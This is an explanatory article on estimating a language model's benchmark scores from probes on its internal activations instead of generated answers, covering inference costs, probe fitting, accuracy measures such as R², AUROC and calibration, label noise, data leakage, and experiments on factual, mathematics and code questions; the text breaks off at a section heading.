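# Predicting a language model's benchmark scores from its internal states instead of generating answers

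## What it costs to score a model, and what is read instead

Input-only prediction estimates how many benchmark questions a language model would answer correctly, without having the model write the answers. The model processes each question once, and researchers record its internal activations. A small statistical model, called a probe, uses these activations to estimate the chance of a correct answer. The predicted score is the average of these estimates over all the questions. This saves most of the computing in a benchmark run, which goes into writing answers rather than processing questions. It is less clear whether a predicted score can replace a measured one or only supplement it.

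### A benchmark run

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for grading the answers. To score a model, an evaluator sends it each question, grades each answer and averages the grades. The grading method depends on the form of the answer. A short program can pick the chosen letter out of a multiple-choice answer, a test suite can run code, and a second language model can compare a free-form answer with the reference answer.

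Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how one company that compares models currently scores them. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge, each model gets one attempt per question, and a language model checks the answers. Smaller sets get repeated attempts, such as five at each of the 40 questions in the hard subset of CritPt, a test of research-level physics. The company also fixes the sampling temperature, which controls how random each word choice is. It is normally 0 for models that answer directly and 0.6 for reasoning models, which write out long working before the final answer.

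### Reading and decoding

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model first processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel, in a single pass called prefill. It then generates the answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. Each new token needs another pass through the model because it depends on the token before it. During both phases, the model stores intermediate results for every token in a memory area called the KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them later.

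*The Cost of Context* (2026) reports that prefill keeps the arithmetic units of the graphics processor (GPU) fully busy, while in decoding the GPU spends most of its time fetching weights and cache entries from memory. According to *DistServe* (2024), which describes a system for running the two phases on separate GPUs, a decoding step moves about as much data as a prefill pass, even though it processes only one new token.

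*Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project that collects evaluation results, assumes in its cost estimates a benchmark of 1,000 questions, each with about 100 tokens of input and 20 tokens of output. For a reasoning model on the same questions, we assume 15,000 tokens per answer, which is within the 5,000 to 30,000 that *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gives as typical for such models on difficult mathematics, science and coding benchmarks.

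| 1,000 questions | Tokens read | Tokens decoded | Passes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-answer model | 100,000 | 20,000 | about 20 |
| Long-reasoning model | 100,000 | 15,000,000 | about 15,000 |
| Reading only | 100,000 | 0 | 1 |

*Reasoning Shift* also lists prices for Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, of $0.195 per million tokens read and $1.56 per million generated. At those rates, reading costs two cents in every row of the table, while generating the answers costs another three cents for the short ones and $23.40 for the long ones. Skipping generation therefore saves only cents on a test of short answers, but nearly the whole cost of a test that calls for long reasoning.

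The example somewhat exaggerates the contrast between models, because a model without special reasoning training often writes out some working too. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question as other models, and took up to ten times as long, on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems.

Running time isn't proportional to the number of passes either, because servers decode many answers at once and each fetch of the weights serves the whole batch. Memory limits the batch size. Arif, Maurya and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* that 128 simultaneous answers of 10,000 tokens each from Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model, need more than 1.3 terabytes for the KV cache alone, while each of their GPUs holds 141 gigabytes. In their sample of 100,000 reasoning questions,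 77% of the prompts had between 50 and 150 tokens, and 45% of the responses had more than 5,000. Decoding took more than 99% of the running time on reasoning workloads.

Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, collected token counts and prices for 27 model configurations on seven benchmarks. In the median run with reasoning switched on, reasoning tokens made up 94.7% of the cost. The median benchmark run in their comparison cost $19.69 at cloud prices, so an evaluator who wants one score for one model can usually afford to generate the answers. The expense becomes an obstacle when a developer wants to score every saved copy of a model in training, or dozens of variants on dozens of tests.

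Agentic benchmarks, in which a model works through many rounds with tools, cost far more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that a single run of one such benchmark, GAIA, cost $2,829 on a frontier model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that its index, which includes agentic work, cost between $0.21 and $2.75 per task for leading models in July 2026. Evaluators would most like to avoid these runs, but reading a model's internal states on the opening prompt covers only the start of such a task.

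### Hidden states and probes

A language model is a stack of layers. At every token position, each layer takes in a vector, which is a list of numbers, and outputs a new one. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) records the hidden states at the last position of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. In the model it examines, this gives 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers for each question. The last position is a natural choice because the model can draw on every earlier token there. At the top layer, one more linear step turns the hidden state at this position into scores for the first token of the answer.

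Chat models make the choice of position slightly harder, because their software wraps each question in a template that ends with a few tokens that mark the start of the reply. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) use cross-validation to choose both the layer and the position among these closing tokens. They fit on four fifths of the training questions, test on the remaining fifth, and repeat until each fifth has been used for testing.

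A probe is a small model that predicts some quantity from hidden states. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum. For a hidden state with components h₁ to hₙ it computes

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

where fitting determines the weights w and the constant b. If the target is a plain right or wrong, a logistic function then squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. With thousands of weights and often only a few thousand questions, a probe can easily memorize its training data. Lugoloobi and colleagues therefore penalize large weights, and *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compresses each vector to 16 numbers before fitting. Probes can also be larger. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, built one as a small transformer, the same type of network as the language model itself, which takes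 in hidden states from many layers.

An accurate linear probe shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from the hidden state, but not whether the model uses that information when it answers. Predicting scores requires only a reliable correlation, though the correlation may depend on something incidental. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that prompt length alone predicts, better than chance, whether a model's code will pass its tests. A probe that relied on length could fail on a benchmark where long questions are no harder than short ones. As a check, the study subtracts from each component of the hidden state whatever prompt length explains linearly, and fits a probe on the remainder.

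Hidden states also depend on a model's weights, so the same question produces different hidden states in different versions of a model. Developers first train a base model, usually on a very large body of text, and then train it further on extra data or rewards to get fine-tuned models. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training. OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, includes a publicly released base model with 7 billion parameters, "Instruct" and "Think" versions trained from it, and public checkpoints from along the way. A researcher who moves from one of these to another can apply the old probe unchanged (a frozen probe) or train a new one on the new model (a refitted probe). Only the frozen probe avoids a new round of graded answers.

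### Success rate and benchmark score

Because decoding usually involves chance, a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The success rate of a question is the probability that the model answers it correctly under fixed sampling settings. The literature also calls it pass@1. Formally it is the expected grade, where a correct answer counts 1 and an incorrect one 0, over all the answers the model might produce. Nobody can list all of those, so researchers sample k answers, grade them g₁ to gₖ, and take the mean:

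ŝ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) / k

Lugoloobi and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question from their smaller models but only five from the larger GPT-OSS-20B, to save compute. Fewer answers make the success rates used to fit a probe noisier. For a question the model gets right half the time, the standard error of the estimated success rate is about 0.07 with 50 answers and 0.22 with five. Even a probe that predicted the true success rates exactly would appear to make errors when measured against these estimates.

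The benchmark score is the mean success rate over the m questions of the benchmark:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark score as a property of the model that any actual run only estimates. Estimation errors on single questions largely cancel in the average. One attempt at each of 1,000 questions estimates the score with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, even though a single grade is a poor estimate of the model's success rate on that question.

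A benchmark score has to be tied to fixed sampling settings because the same weights can score differently under different settings. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, lets the user choose how much it reasons. When Lugoloobi and colleagues took the majority answer out of five, the model's average score over three mathematics sets was 86.6% at the low setting and 92.0% at the high one. A probe fitted to answers from one setting predicts success at that setting.

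### From graded answers to a prediction

The procedure has four steps.

1. Have the model decode one or more answers to each question in a training set, and grade them. The share of correct answers becomes the question's label.
2. Record the model's hidden states as it reads the same questions.
3. Fit the probe so that its output for each question comes as close as possible to the label.
4. For new questions, run only the reading pass, apply the probe, and average its outputs to get a predicted score.

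Liu and colleagues followed this scheme on eight benchmarks. For MATH, they used about 6,000 training questions and 500 test questions, and sampled eight answers per question for checkpoints of the base model.

The finished probe works from the inputs alone, but fitting it requires graded answers, which take as long to decode as any others. Liu and colleagues spent 5.9 hours collecting them from the OLMo 3 base model, 35.5 hours from the Instruct version and 112 hours from the Think version, while training the probe took about two and a half hours each time. Building a probe to predict one benchmark score once can easily take longer than the run it was meant to save. The time savings come from reusing the probe, and Liu and colleagues measured large speed-ups per checkpoint once a probe was in place.

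A probe can be reused on new questions put to the same model, or on the same questions put to a new model, such as a later checkpoint. It can work in one case and fail in the other. Liu and colleagues used the stricter arrangement, keeping test questions out of the probe's training data. They point out, however, that a developer following a training run could fit the probe on the benchmark's own questions, since only the model changes.

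### Questions, scores and rankings of models

Studies of input-only prediction differ in what they predict: which questions a given model will get right, what that model's benchmark score is, or which of several models scores higher. Predictions about individual questions are useful for software that sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, while predictions of which model scores higher are useful to a developer choosing between two fine-tuned versions.

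A probe can predict one target well and another badly. If it overestimates every question's success rate by exactly 0.2, it still ranks the questions correctly, but its predicted benchmark score is 20 points too high. If it makes the same error on every model, it also ranks the models correctly. A predictor that assigns the true average success rate to every question gets the benchmark score exactly right but can't distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

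Comparing two models can require more precision than scoring one. An error of three points may be harmless in a rough estimate of one model's score, but it can reverse the order of two models that are two points apart. Scores from generated answers have the same problem. Hariri and colleagues divide the gap between two models' scores by the combined uncertainty of those scores, and require a ratio of at least 1.645 for 95% confidence in the order. If each score has a standard error of 1.6 points, the gap must be at least about 3.7 points.

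An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that a probe can rank models and questions well but still predict scores badly. They damaged an OLMo 3 checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights, at two strengths, and compared predicted with actual scores on six pooled benchmarks. The actual score fell from 49.8% to 45.9% with the weaker noise and to 29.2% with the stronger. The predicted score fell from 51.6% to 50.4% and then 45.6%, so the probe put the three versions in the right order. It also remained nearly as good at telling questions apart. For a probe fitted on the undamaged checkpoint, the chance of rating a question the model tended to get right above one it tended to get wrong fell only from 0.79 to 0.76. But the predicted score for the most damaged version was 16 points too high, and the predicted drop was less than a third of the actual drop.

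## How the accuracy of a prediction is measured

The probe that Liu and colleagues applied to their damaged checkpoints would do perfectly on a measure of ranking but poorly on a measure of error. An evaluator therefore has to choose a measure that fits what is being predicted, whether that is the result on each question, one model's score or the ranking of several models.

In the formulas, yᵢ is the actual value for item i, ŷᵢ is the predicted value, and ȳ is the mean of the actual values. An item can be a question put to one model, with the model's success rate on that question as its value, or it can be a model, with its benchmark score as its value. The same formula can give very different results in the two cases.

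### Error, R² and correlation

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss:

MAE = (|y₁ − ŷ₁| + … + |yₙ − ŷₙ|) / n

The prediction error across models is measured in benchmark points, so a developer can compare it directly with the gap between two candidate models. It doesn't show whether the prediction was difficult. An error of two points is impressive if the models' scores range from 20 to 90, but easy to achieve if every model scores about 62.

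The coefficient of determination, R², adds a comparison with guessing the mean every time:

R² = 1 − SSE / SST

SSE = Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

SST = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

A perfect predictor has an R² of 1, and one that does only as well as always predicting the mean has an R² of 0. On its own training data, a least-squares regression with a constant term can't have an R² below 0, because always predicting the mean is one of its possible fits. On held-out data, R² can take any value from minus infinity to 1. *The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) defines this version as a comparison between the predictor and one that uses only the average.

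Pearson's correlation r measures how closely predicted and actual values follow a straight line. With m for the mean prediction,

r = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)(ŷᵢ − m) / √(Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² × Σ(ŷᵢ − m)²)

Adding a constant to every prediction, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change r. Suppose three models score 60, 62 and 64, and a probe predicts 70, 72 and 74. Then r is 1, but the squared errors add up to 300 and SST is 8, so R² is −36.5.

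R² equals the square of the correlation r when a least-squares fit is scored on its training data. On held-out data, r² is the R² that the predictions would have if they were shifted and rescaled to fit the true values as well as possible, so the actual R² can never exceed it. *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) gives formulas for how large the gap can become. For a least-squares regression on 30 models with 10 evenly distributed features each, the features must explain about 39% of the variation among all such models for the regression to predict as well, on average, as always guessing the mean. At that point the expected R² is 0 but the expected correlation is about 0.43, so a study that reported only the correlation would make a useless predictor look moderately good. A well-chosen penalty on large weights nearly closes the gap between R² and r².

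Papers also use the name R² for both quantities. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) writes Q² for the version that can be negative, to distinguish it from the squared correlation. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked language models to forecast how much a proposed change would improve a machine-learning system. Their R² of 0.49 for the best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, is the squared correlation from a fitted line, and they report the line's slope of 0.61 separately. They conclude from the slope that the forecasts were too timid, but the slope doesn't show this, because they fitted forecasts to outcomes. A line fitted that way has a slope below 1 even for a well-calibrated forecaster, unless the forecasts are perfect. Fitting outcomes to forecasts instead gives a slope of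 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8, which means that differences between forecasts were on average somewhat too large.

A rank correlation measures more directly whether a predictor puts models in the right order. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of values. Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so without ties a value of 0.6 means that the predictor ordered 80% of pairs correctly. Neither coefficient depends on the size of the gaps between scores. For example, putting a pair in the wrong order lowers Kendall's coefficient by the same amount whether the two models differ by a tenth of a point or by thirty points.

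### The effect of spread

R² across models depends on how far apart the models are. Dividing both sums by the number of models gives

R² = 1 − (typical error / standard deviation of the true scores)²

where the typical error is the root of the mean squared error. The same typical error of 2 points produces very different values:

| Standard deviation of true scores | R² |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.96 |
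| 5 points | 0.84 |
| 2 points | 0 |
| 1.5 points | −0.78 |

Fine-tuned versions of one model often have similar benchmark scores because they share most of their training, while scores vary widely across a pool of small and large models from several developers. An R² of 0.96 on the diverse pool is therefore weak evidence that the predictor can separate ten fine-tuned versions of one base model, even if its errors stay the same size.

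A predictor can also get a high R² on a mixed pool just by recognizing which family a model belongs to. For example, if one family has scores around 30 and another around 80, each with a standard deviation of 2 points, a predictor that returns the family average reaches an R² of 0.99 over the pool but 0 within either family. Computing R² separately for each base model reveals this problem.

### Question difficulty and model ability

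A model's success rate on a question depends on how hard the question is for models in general, how well the model does on most questions, and the model's particular strengths and weaknesses. For example, an otherwise strong model may fail at geometry.

A predictor can look accurate even if it has learned only how difficult the questions are. Suppose three models score 60, 62 and 64, and such a predictor gives each of them a score of 62. If all three models tend to miss the same questions, it may rank the questions well within each model. Across models, its errors are 2, 0 and 2 points, so the sum of squared errors (SSE) equals the total sum of squares (SST), and R² is 0. The correlation across models is undefined because the predictions don't vary.

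Pooling every combination of model and question hides the failure. If success rates differ between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the models differ only by the same amount on every question, then differences between questions account for 99.7% of the total variance. The predictor in the example could therefore reach a pooled R² of 0.997 without any information about which model is better.

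Some studies of difficulty train probes on labels that are the same for every model. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) trained probes on 60 model variants using one difficulty score per problem, based on human success rates for one set of problems and language models' success rates for another. A probe that reproduced those labels perfectly would give the same output for the weakest variant as for the strongest, so it could not predict the difference in their scores. Labels can instead come from a single model's answers, but *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) warns that one model's errors reflect both the difficulty of a question and that model's own weaknesses. This complicates the study of difficulty, but a forecast of that model's score has to account for its weaknesses.

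### AUROC and calibration

When each question has a single graded answer, the label is only right or wrong. The usual measure is then AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Lugoloobi and colleagues use it for such labels, and Spearman's coefficient for success rates. It compares each success with each failure:

AUROC = (pairs with the success rated higher + half the tied pairs) / (successes × failures)

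Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that applying any strictly increasing function to the predictions therefore leaves it unchanged. For example, if a probe predicts a benchmark score of 70% and someone halves all its outputs, the predicted score falls to 35% but AUROC stays the same, so even an AUROC of 1 doesn't guarantee that the predicted score is accurate.

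A predictor can have a high AUROC even when its average estimate is wrong. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines a tool that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. On 894 patients, the tool had an AUROC of 0.91, but its average estimate was about nine points below the 49% of patients who had a malignant tumor. If the patients were benchmark questions and the malignant tumors were correct answers, the predicted score would be about nine points too low.

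Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed rates. Its simplest form compares the two averages, which for a benchmark means comparing the predicted score with the actual one. A stricter form sorts questions into groups by predicted success rate, and checks whether the model gets about 70% right among those predicted at 70%. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the gaps:

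ECE = Σ (share of questions in group b) × |mean prediction in b − observed rate in b|

The error in the overall average can't be larger than the ECE, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the average but add up in the ECE. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 and an ECE of 0.014 for a probe on a model with 4 billion parameters, so the probe's average prediction on that test data was within 1.4 percentage points of the observed rate. The AUROC alone doesn't limit this error. Calibration can change when the probe, the model or the questions change.

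The Brier score reflects both how well the predictions order the questions and how well they are calibrated. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so lower is better. R² across questions is 1 minus the ratio of this score to the Brier score of always predicting the observed average.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than a poor ranking. An evaluator with some graded answers from the new model can improve calibration by fitting a correction that raises or lowers the predictions. *proxymate* (2026) points out that no strictly increasing correction improves AUROC, Spearman's coefficient or Kendall's, so a probe that ranks questions badly needs new training or new inputs.

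| Measure | Success on single questions | One model's benchmark score | Order of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC or rank correlation across questions | Order only | No | No |
| R² or Brier score across questions | Yes | Only a loose limit on the error | No |
| Comparison of average prediction and actual score | No | Yes | Only if repeated for each model |
| MAE across models | No | Yes, in points | Only if far below the gaps |
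| R² across models | No | Yes, relative to the spread | A high value implies mostly correct order |
| Rank correlation across models | No | No | Yes |

Pooling several benchmarks distorts AUROC as well. Suppose a model gets 90% right on one benchmark and 10% on another of the same size. A predictor that only identifies which benchmark a question comes from has a pooled AUROC of 0.90, but an AUROC of 0.5 within each benchmark. Pooling can also lower AUROC. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) constructs a score that separates successes from failures perfectly inside every group, but orders the groups almost entirely by an arbitrary label. With ten equal groups, its pooled AUROC is 0.55.

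They also compared 35 existing uncertainty measures on 11,019 answers from Stable LM 2 12B across four tasks. In the half of the data they kept for confirmation, there were 239 pairs of measures in which one beat the other on all four tasks. In 66 of those pairs, the measure that lost on every task did better on some mixture of the same tasks. Putting each measure on a common rank scale within each task removed all 66 reversals.

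### Noise in the labels and the scores

If a model's success rate on a question is p, the share of correct answers among n samples has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. This noise limits how well even a perfect predictor can score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses an example in which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true rates then have a variance of 1/12, and a single graded answer adds noise with an average variance of 1/6. A predictor that gave every true rate exactly would therefore reach an R² across questions of only 0.33 against single answers, 0.71 against the mean of five and 0.96 against the mean of fifty. Its AUROC against single answers would be 0.83. A probe with an AUROC of 0.80 could therefore be close to the best possible on such a benchmark, but well below it on a benchmark where the model nearly always succeeds on some questions and nearly always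 fails on the rest.

For a benchmark score over m fixed questions with n independent answers each, the standard error is

SE = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / n) / m

With 1,000 questions, one answer each and Miller's even spread of difficulty, the standard error from the randomness of the answers alone is 1.3 percentage points. If the score is used to estimate the model's skill on similar questions in general, the choice of questions adds uncertainty. When each question has one answer, graded right or wrong, the standard error including both sources is √(S(1 − S)/m), where S is the score and m is the number of questions. For 1,000 questions, this is at most the 1.6 points given earlier. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, where a score of 50% has a standard error of 4 points.

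Repeated answers reduce only the first kind of noise. In Miller's example, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, six cut it by five ninths, and the most that repetition can cut is two thirds. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language-teaching skills with 1,000 tasks and three runs of each, attributes 85% to 92% of the variance to differences between tasks. A predictor and a benchmark run that use the same questions share this part of the variance, so it has little effect on a comparison on that benchmark, but it matters when a study extends its conclusion to new questions.

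Questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage, provide less independent information than the same number of unrelated questions. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error of the score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Noise in the scores lowers R² most when the models' true scores are close together. If the true scores of ten fine-tuned versions have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and each measured score has a standard error of 1.3, even a predictor that gave every true score exactly would have an expected R² of only about 0.57. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it would reach 0.98. Ten models are also too few to estimate the spread precisely. Under the normal approximation that Hawinkel and colleagues use, the estimated variance of ten scores has a relative standard error of 47%, which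 makes R² uncertain too because this variance is in its denominator.

The measured order of two models can also be wrong, and a correct prediction then counts as an error. An evaluator can reduce this risk by comparing the models question by question, which cancels much of their shared variation because models tend to succeed on the same questions. For HumanEval, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for a significant result when the evaluator compares only their scores, by 8 points with question-by-question comparison, and by 2 to 4 points when the evaluator also averages over many answers per question.

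### Related items on both sides of a split

Held-out data gives a reliable estimate of a predictor's accuracy only if it differs from the training data as much as the data the predictor will later be used on. Leakage occurs when nearly identical items appear in both the training and test data. If two wordings of one problem, or several questions about one passage, are split across the two sets, a probe can reproduce a label from training instead of predicting it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) divides its data by question because hidden states from one chain of reasoning are very similar. Movahhedrad and colleagues kept all questions about the same story in the same half of the data.

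Models can leak between the training and test sets in the same way. Two checkpoints a few hundred training steps apart are almost the same model, and fine-tuned versions of one base model have similar hidden states and often similar scores. A random split of such models mainly tests whether the predictor can interpolate between closely related models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* found a related weakness in a different technique, which estimates a full score from answers to a few of the questions. All 11 methods it tested on 19 benchmarks depended on similarity between models, and they became much less effective when the new models were more accurate than the models the methods had already seen.

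How the data should be split into training and test sets depends on how the probe will be used. A developer who will apply it to further versions of a known base model can train it on other versions of that model, but should hold out whole fine-tuning runs rather than single checkpoints. Researchers who want to show that a probe works on unfamiliar base models must hold out entire model families, and if they also want to show that it works on new benchmarks, they must hold out the questions too. They must also choose the layer, token position and penalty without looking at the test data.

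### What a report should contain

For predictions about single questions, a report should give AUROC or a rank correlation separately for each model and benchmark, with a calibration plot. Recalibrating the probe requires separate data. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) splits its held-out questions in two, fits the correction on one half and measures calibration error on the other.

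For benchmark scores, a list of every model's predicted and actual scores is most useful, because readers can compute any of the measures from it. The report should also give the mean absolute error, R² (calculated as 1 − SSE/SST), the standard deviation of the true scores, and the standard error of each measured score. It should state the sampling settings, the number of answers per question, and how the researchers split the models and questions. For rankings, it should give the share of model pairs predicted in the right order, both for all pairs and for only those whose measured scores differ by more than the noise.

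These figures mean little without a simple baseline for comparison. For single questions, the baseline can be a predictor that uses only the text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* reports an AUROC of 0.81 for the probe and 0.78 for a text baseline, so the hidden states add little to the information in the text. The margin is much wider in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, with 0.88 for the probe and 0.66 for prompt length, though prompt length is a weaker baseline than a full set of text features.

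For fine-tuned models, the natural baseline is to predict that each one will get the same score as its base model. This requires one benchmark run per base model and no probe. Similar rules can predict well in other fields. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of hospital assessments, found that repeating the previous value was right 96% of the time and that trained models had no consistent advantage over simple rules.

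Suppose a base model scores 61 and its three fine-tuned versions score 60, 62 and 64. Copying the base score gives a mean absolute error of 1.7 points. A probe that predicts 62, 64 and 66 has a larger error, of 2 points, but puts the versions in the right order, which copying can't do. A direct comparison replaces the mean in R² with the score bᵢ of each version's base model:

Gain over copying = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − bᵢ)²

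The result for this probe is −0.09. The probe would help a developer choose among the three versions, but copying the base score would give a better estimate of how well they perform.

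## Experiments on one model: predicting success from the question alone

The simplest test of input-only prediction uses a single model. Researchers fit a probe on some questions and test it on the rest. These experiments can show that a probe ranks questions well, but not that its predictions would change if the model got better or worse.

Most of these probes rank questions well above chance, with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.9, but it is harder to establish what they detect. The hidden states may carry information about what this model can do, or only about how hard the question is for any model.

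### Factual questions

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model saw three examples before each question and answered at temperature 0, so every question had one graded answer. The training questions came from TriviaQA, a large general-knowledge set. The researchers avoided multiple-choice questions because a model can get those right by guessing.

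Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be. It takes the average hidden state μ₁ over questions the model got right and the average μ₀ over those it got wrong, and uses the difference w = μ₁ − μ₀ as a direction. The score of a new question with hidden state h is its position along that direction,

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / |w|

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score is not a probability, so the study mainly measures how well it ranks questions.

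The researchers set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose a layer for each model. Early layers did poorly, and performance leveled off around the middle of the network. The best was layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

On other TriviaQA questions, the probes had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83. The team also applied the same directions, without refitting, to narrower question sets it had built from public tables. The AUROC was 0.73 to 0.88 for naming the country a city is in, 0.68 to 0.83 for the birth years of notable people, and 0.59 to 0.77 for the winners of Olympic events. Training on 2,560 questions gave the same performance as training on the full set of more than 48,000.

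Some models answered "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for a specific answer. Those questions had lower scores than the ones the models tried and got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction also measures something like confidence.

### From facts to mathematics

The same directions did little or no better than chance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.60. They did better on bare sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86, so numbers alone were not the obstacle. Using more trivia questions did not improve the GSM8K results, and even picking the layer that turned out to work best on GSM8K raised the highest AUROC only to 0.68.

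The hidden states do contain some information about success on word problems. As a yes-or-no classifier, the trivia direction was right about 50% of the time on GSM8K, while a direction fitted on GSM8K itself was right 65% to 67% of the time. These figures appear to be for equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Directions fitted on different datasets were mostly close to perpendicular, except those for cities and notable people. An evaluator therefore can't use a direction fitted on trivia questions to predict a mathematics score.

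The models solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems, whereas a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model in the study by Lugoloobi and colleagues solved 94%. The short example answers in the prompt probably led the models to skip most of the intermediate steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a probe can predict success after long reasoning.

### Mathematics and code

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their probes directly on mathematics problems. On the 5,000 test questions of MATH, a linear probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B predicted whether the majority answer out of five would be right with an AUROC of 0.85. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.72 on GSM8K, close to the 0.77 of a probe trained on GSM8K. Probes transferred much worse in other cases. For GPT-OSS-20B at its medium reasoning setting, a probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of only 0.54 on MATH, compared with 0.85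 for one trained on MATH.

The label depends on the sampling settings and on how the evaluator combines the answers. If a model solves a problem on 30% of independent attempts, at least one of five attempts will succeed 83% of the time, but a majority vote will usually fail if the wrong attempts agree on an answer. The hidden states are the same under both rules, so a probe fitted to one rule gives the wrong score for the other.

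Two of the study's conclusions about decoding rest on very few questions. The first is that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average AUROC fell from 0.78 at the low reasoning setting to 0.64 at the high one. That average gives equal weight to MATH, GSM8K (1,319 test questions) and the 2025 AIME competition (30 problems). At the high setting, the model failed only two of the 30 AIME problems, so the AUROC of 0.375 on AIME comes from 56 pairs of one failed and one solved problem.

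| Test set | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| AMC problems (not in the average) | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |

On MATH, the largest set, there is no decline. The drops on GSM8K and on AMC, another school competition, suggest that longer reasoning makes prediction harder on some material, but by less than the average implies. The study also reports that a small neural network recovers much of the loss, averaging 0.76 at the high setting. This gain comes from the same two AIME failures, and the network did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K.

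The other conclusion is that success with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, is easier to predict than success by majority vote. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the averages were 0.84 for greedy decoding and 0.76 for majority vote. The two were equal on MATH, and most of the gap came from AIME, where the model solved two problems with greedy decoding and five by majority vote.

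For code, Lugoloobi and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, and counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts passed. The AUROC was about 0.90 for two Qwen2.5-Coder models, which solved about 15% of the problems, and around 0.7 for GPT-OSS-20B, which solved nearly 80%.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, with one attempt per task, and the model passed 40% of them. The probe is a logistic regression on a compressed hidden state from one of the last eight of the model's 36 layers, with the layer chosen using only the training tasks. Its average AUROC over 50 random splits was 0.881, with a stated margin of 0.008. The margin covers only variation between splits of the same 444 tasks. The choice of tasks adds a standard error of about 0.02, by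 a standard approximation.

### Step-by-step reasoning

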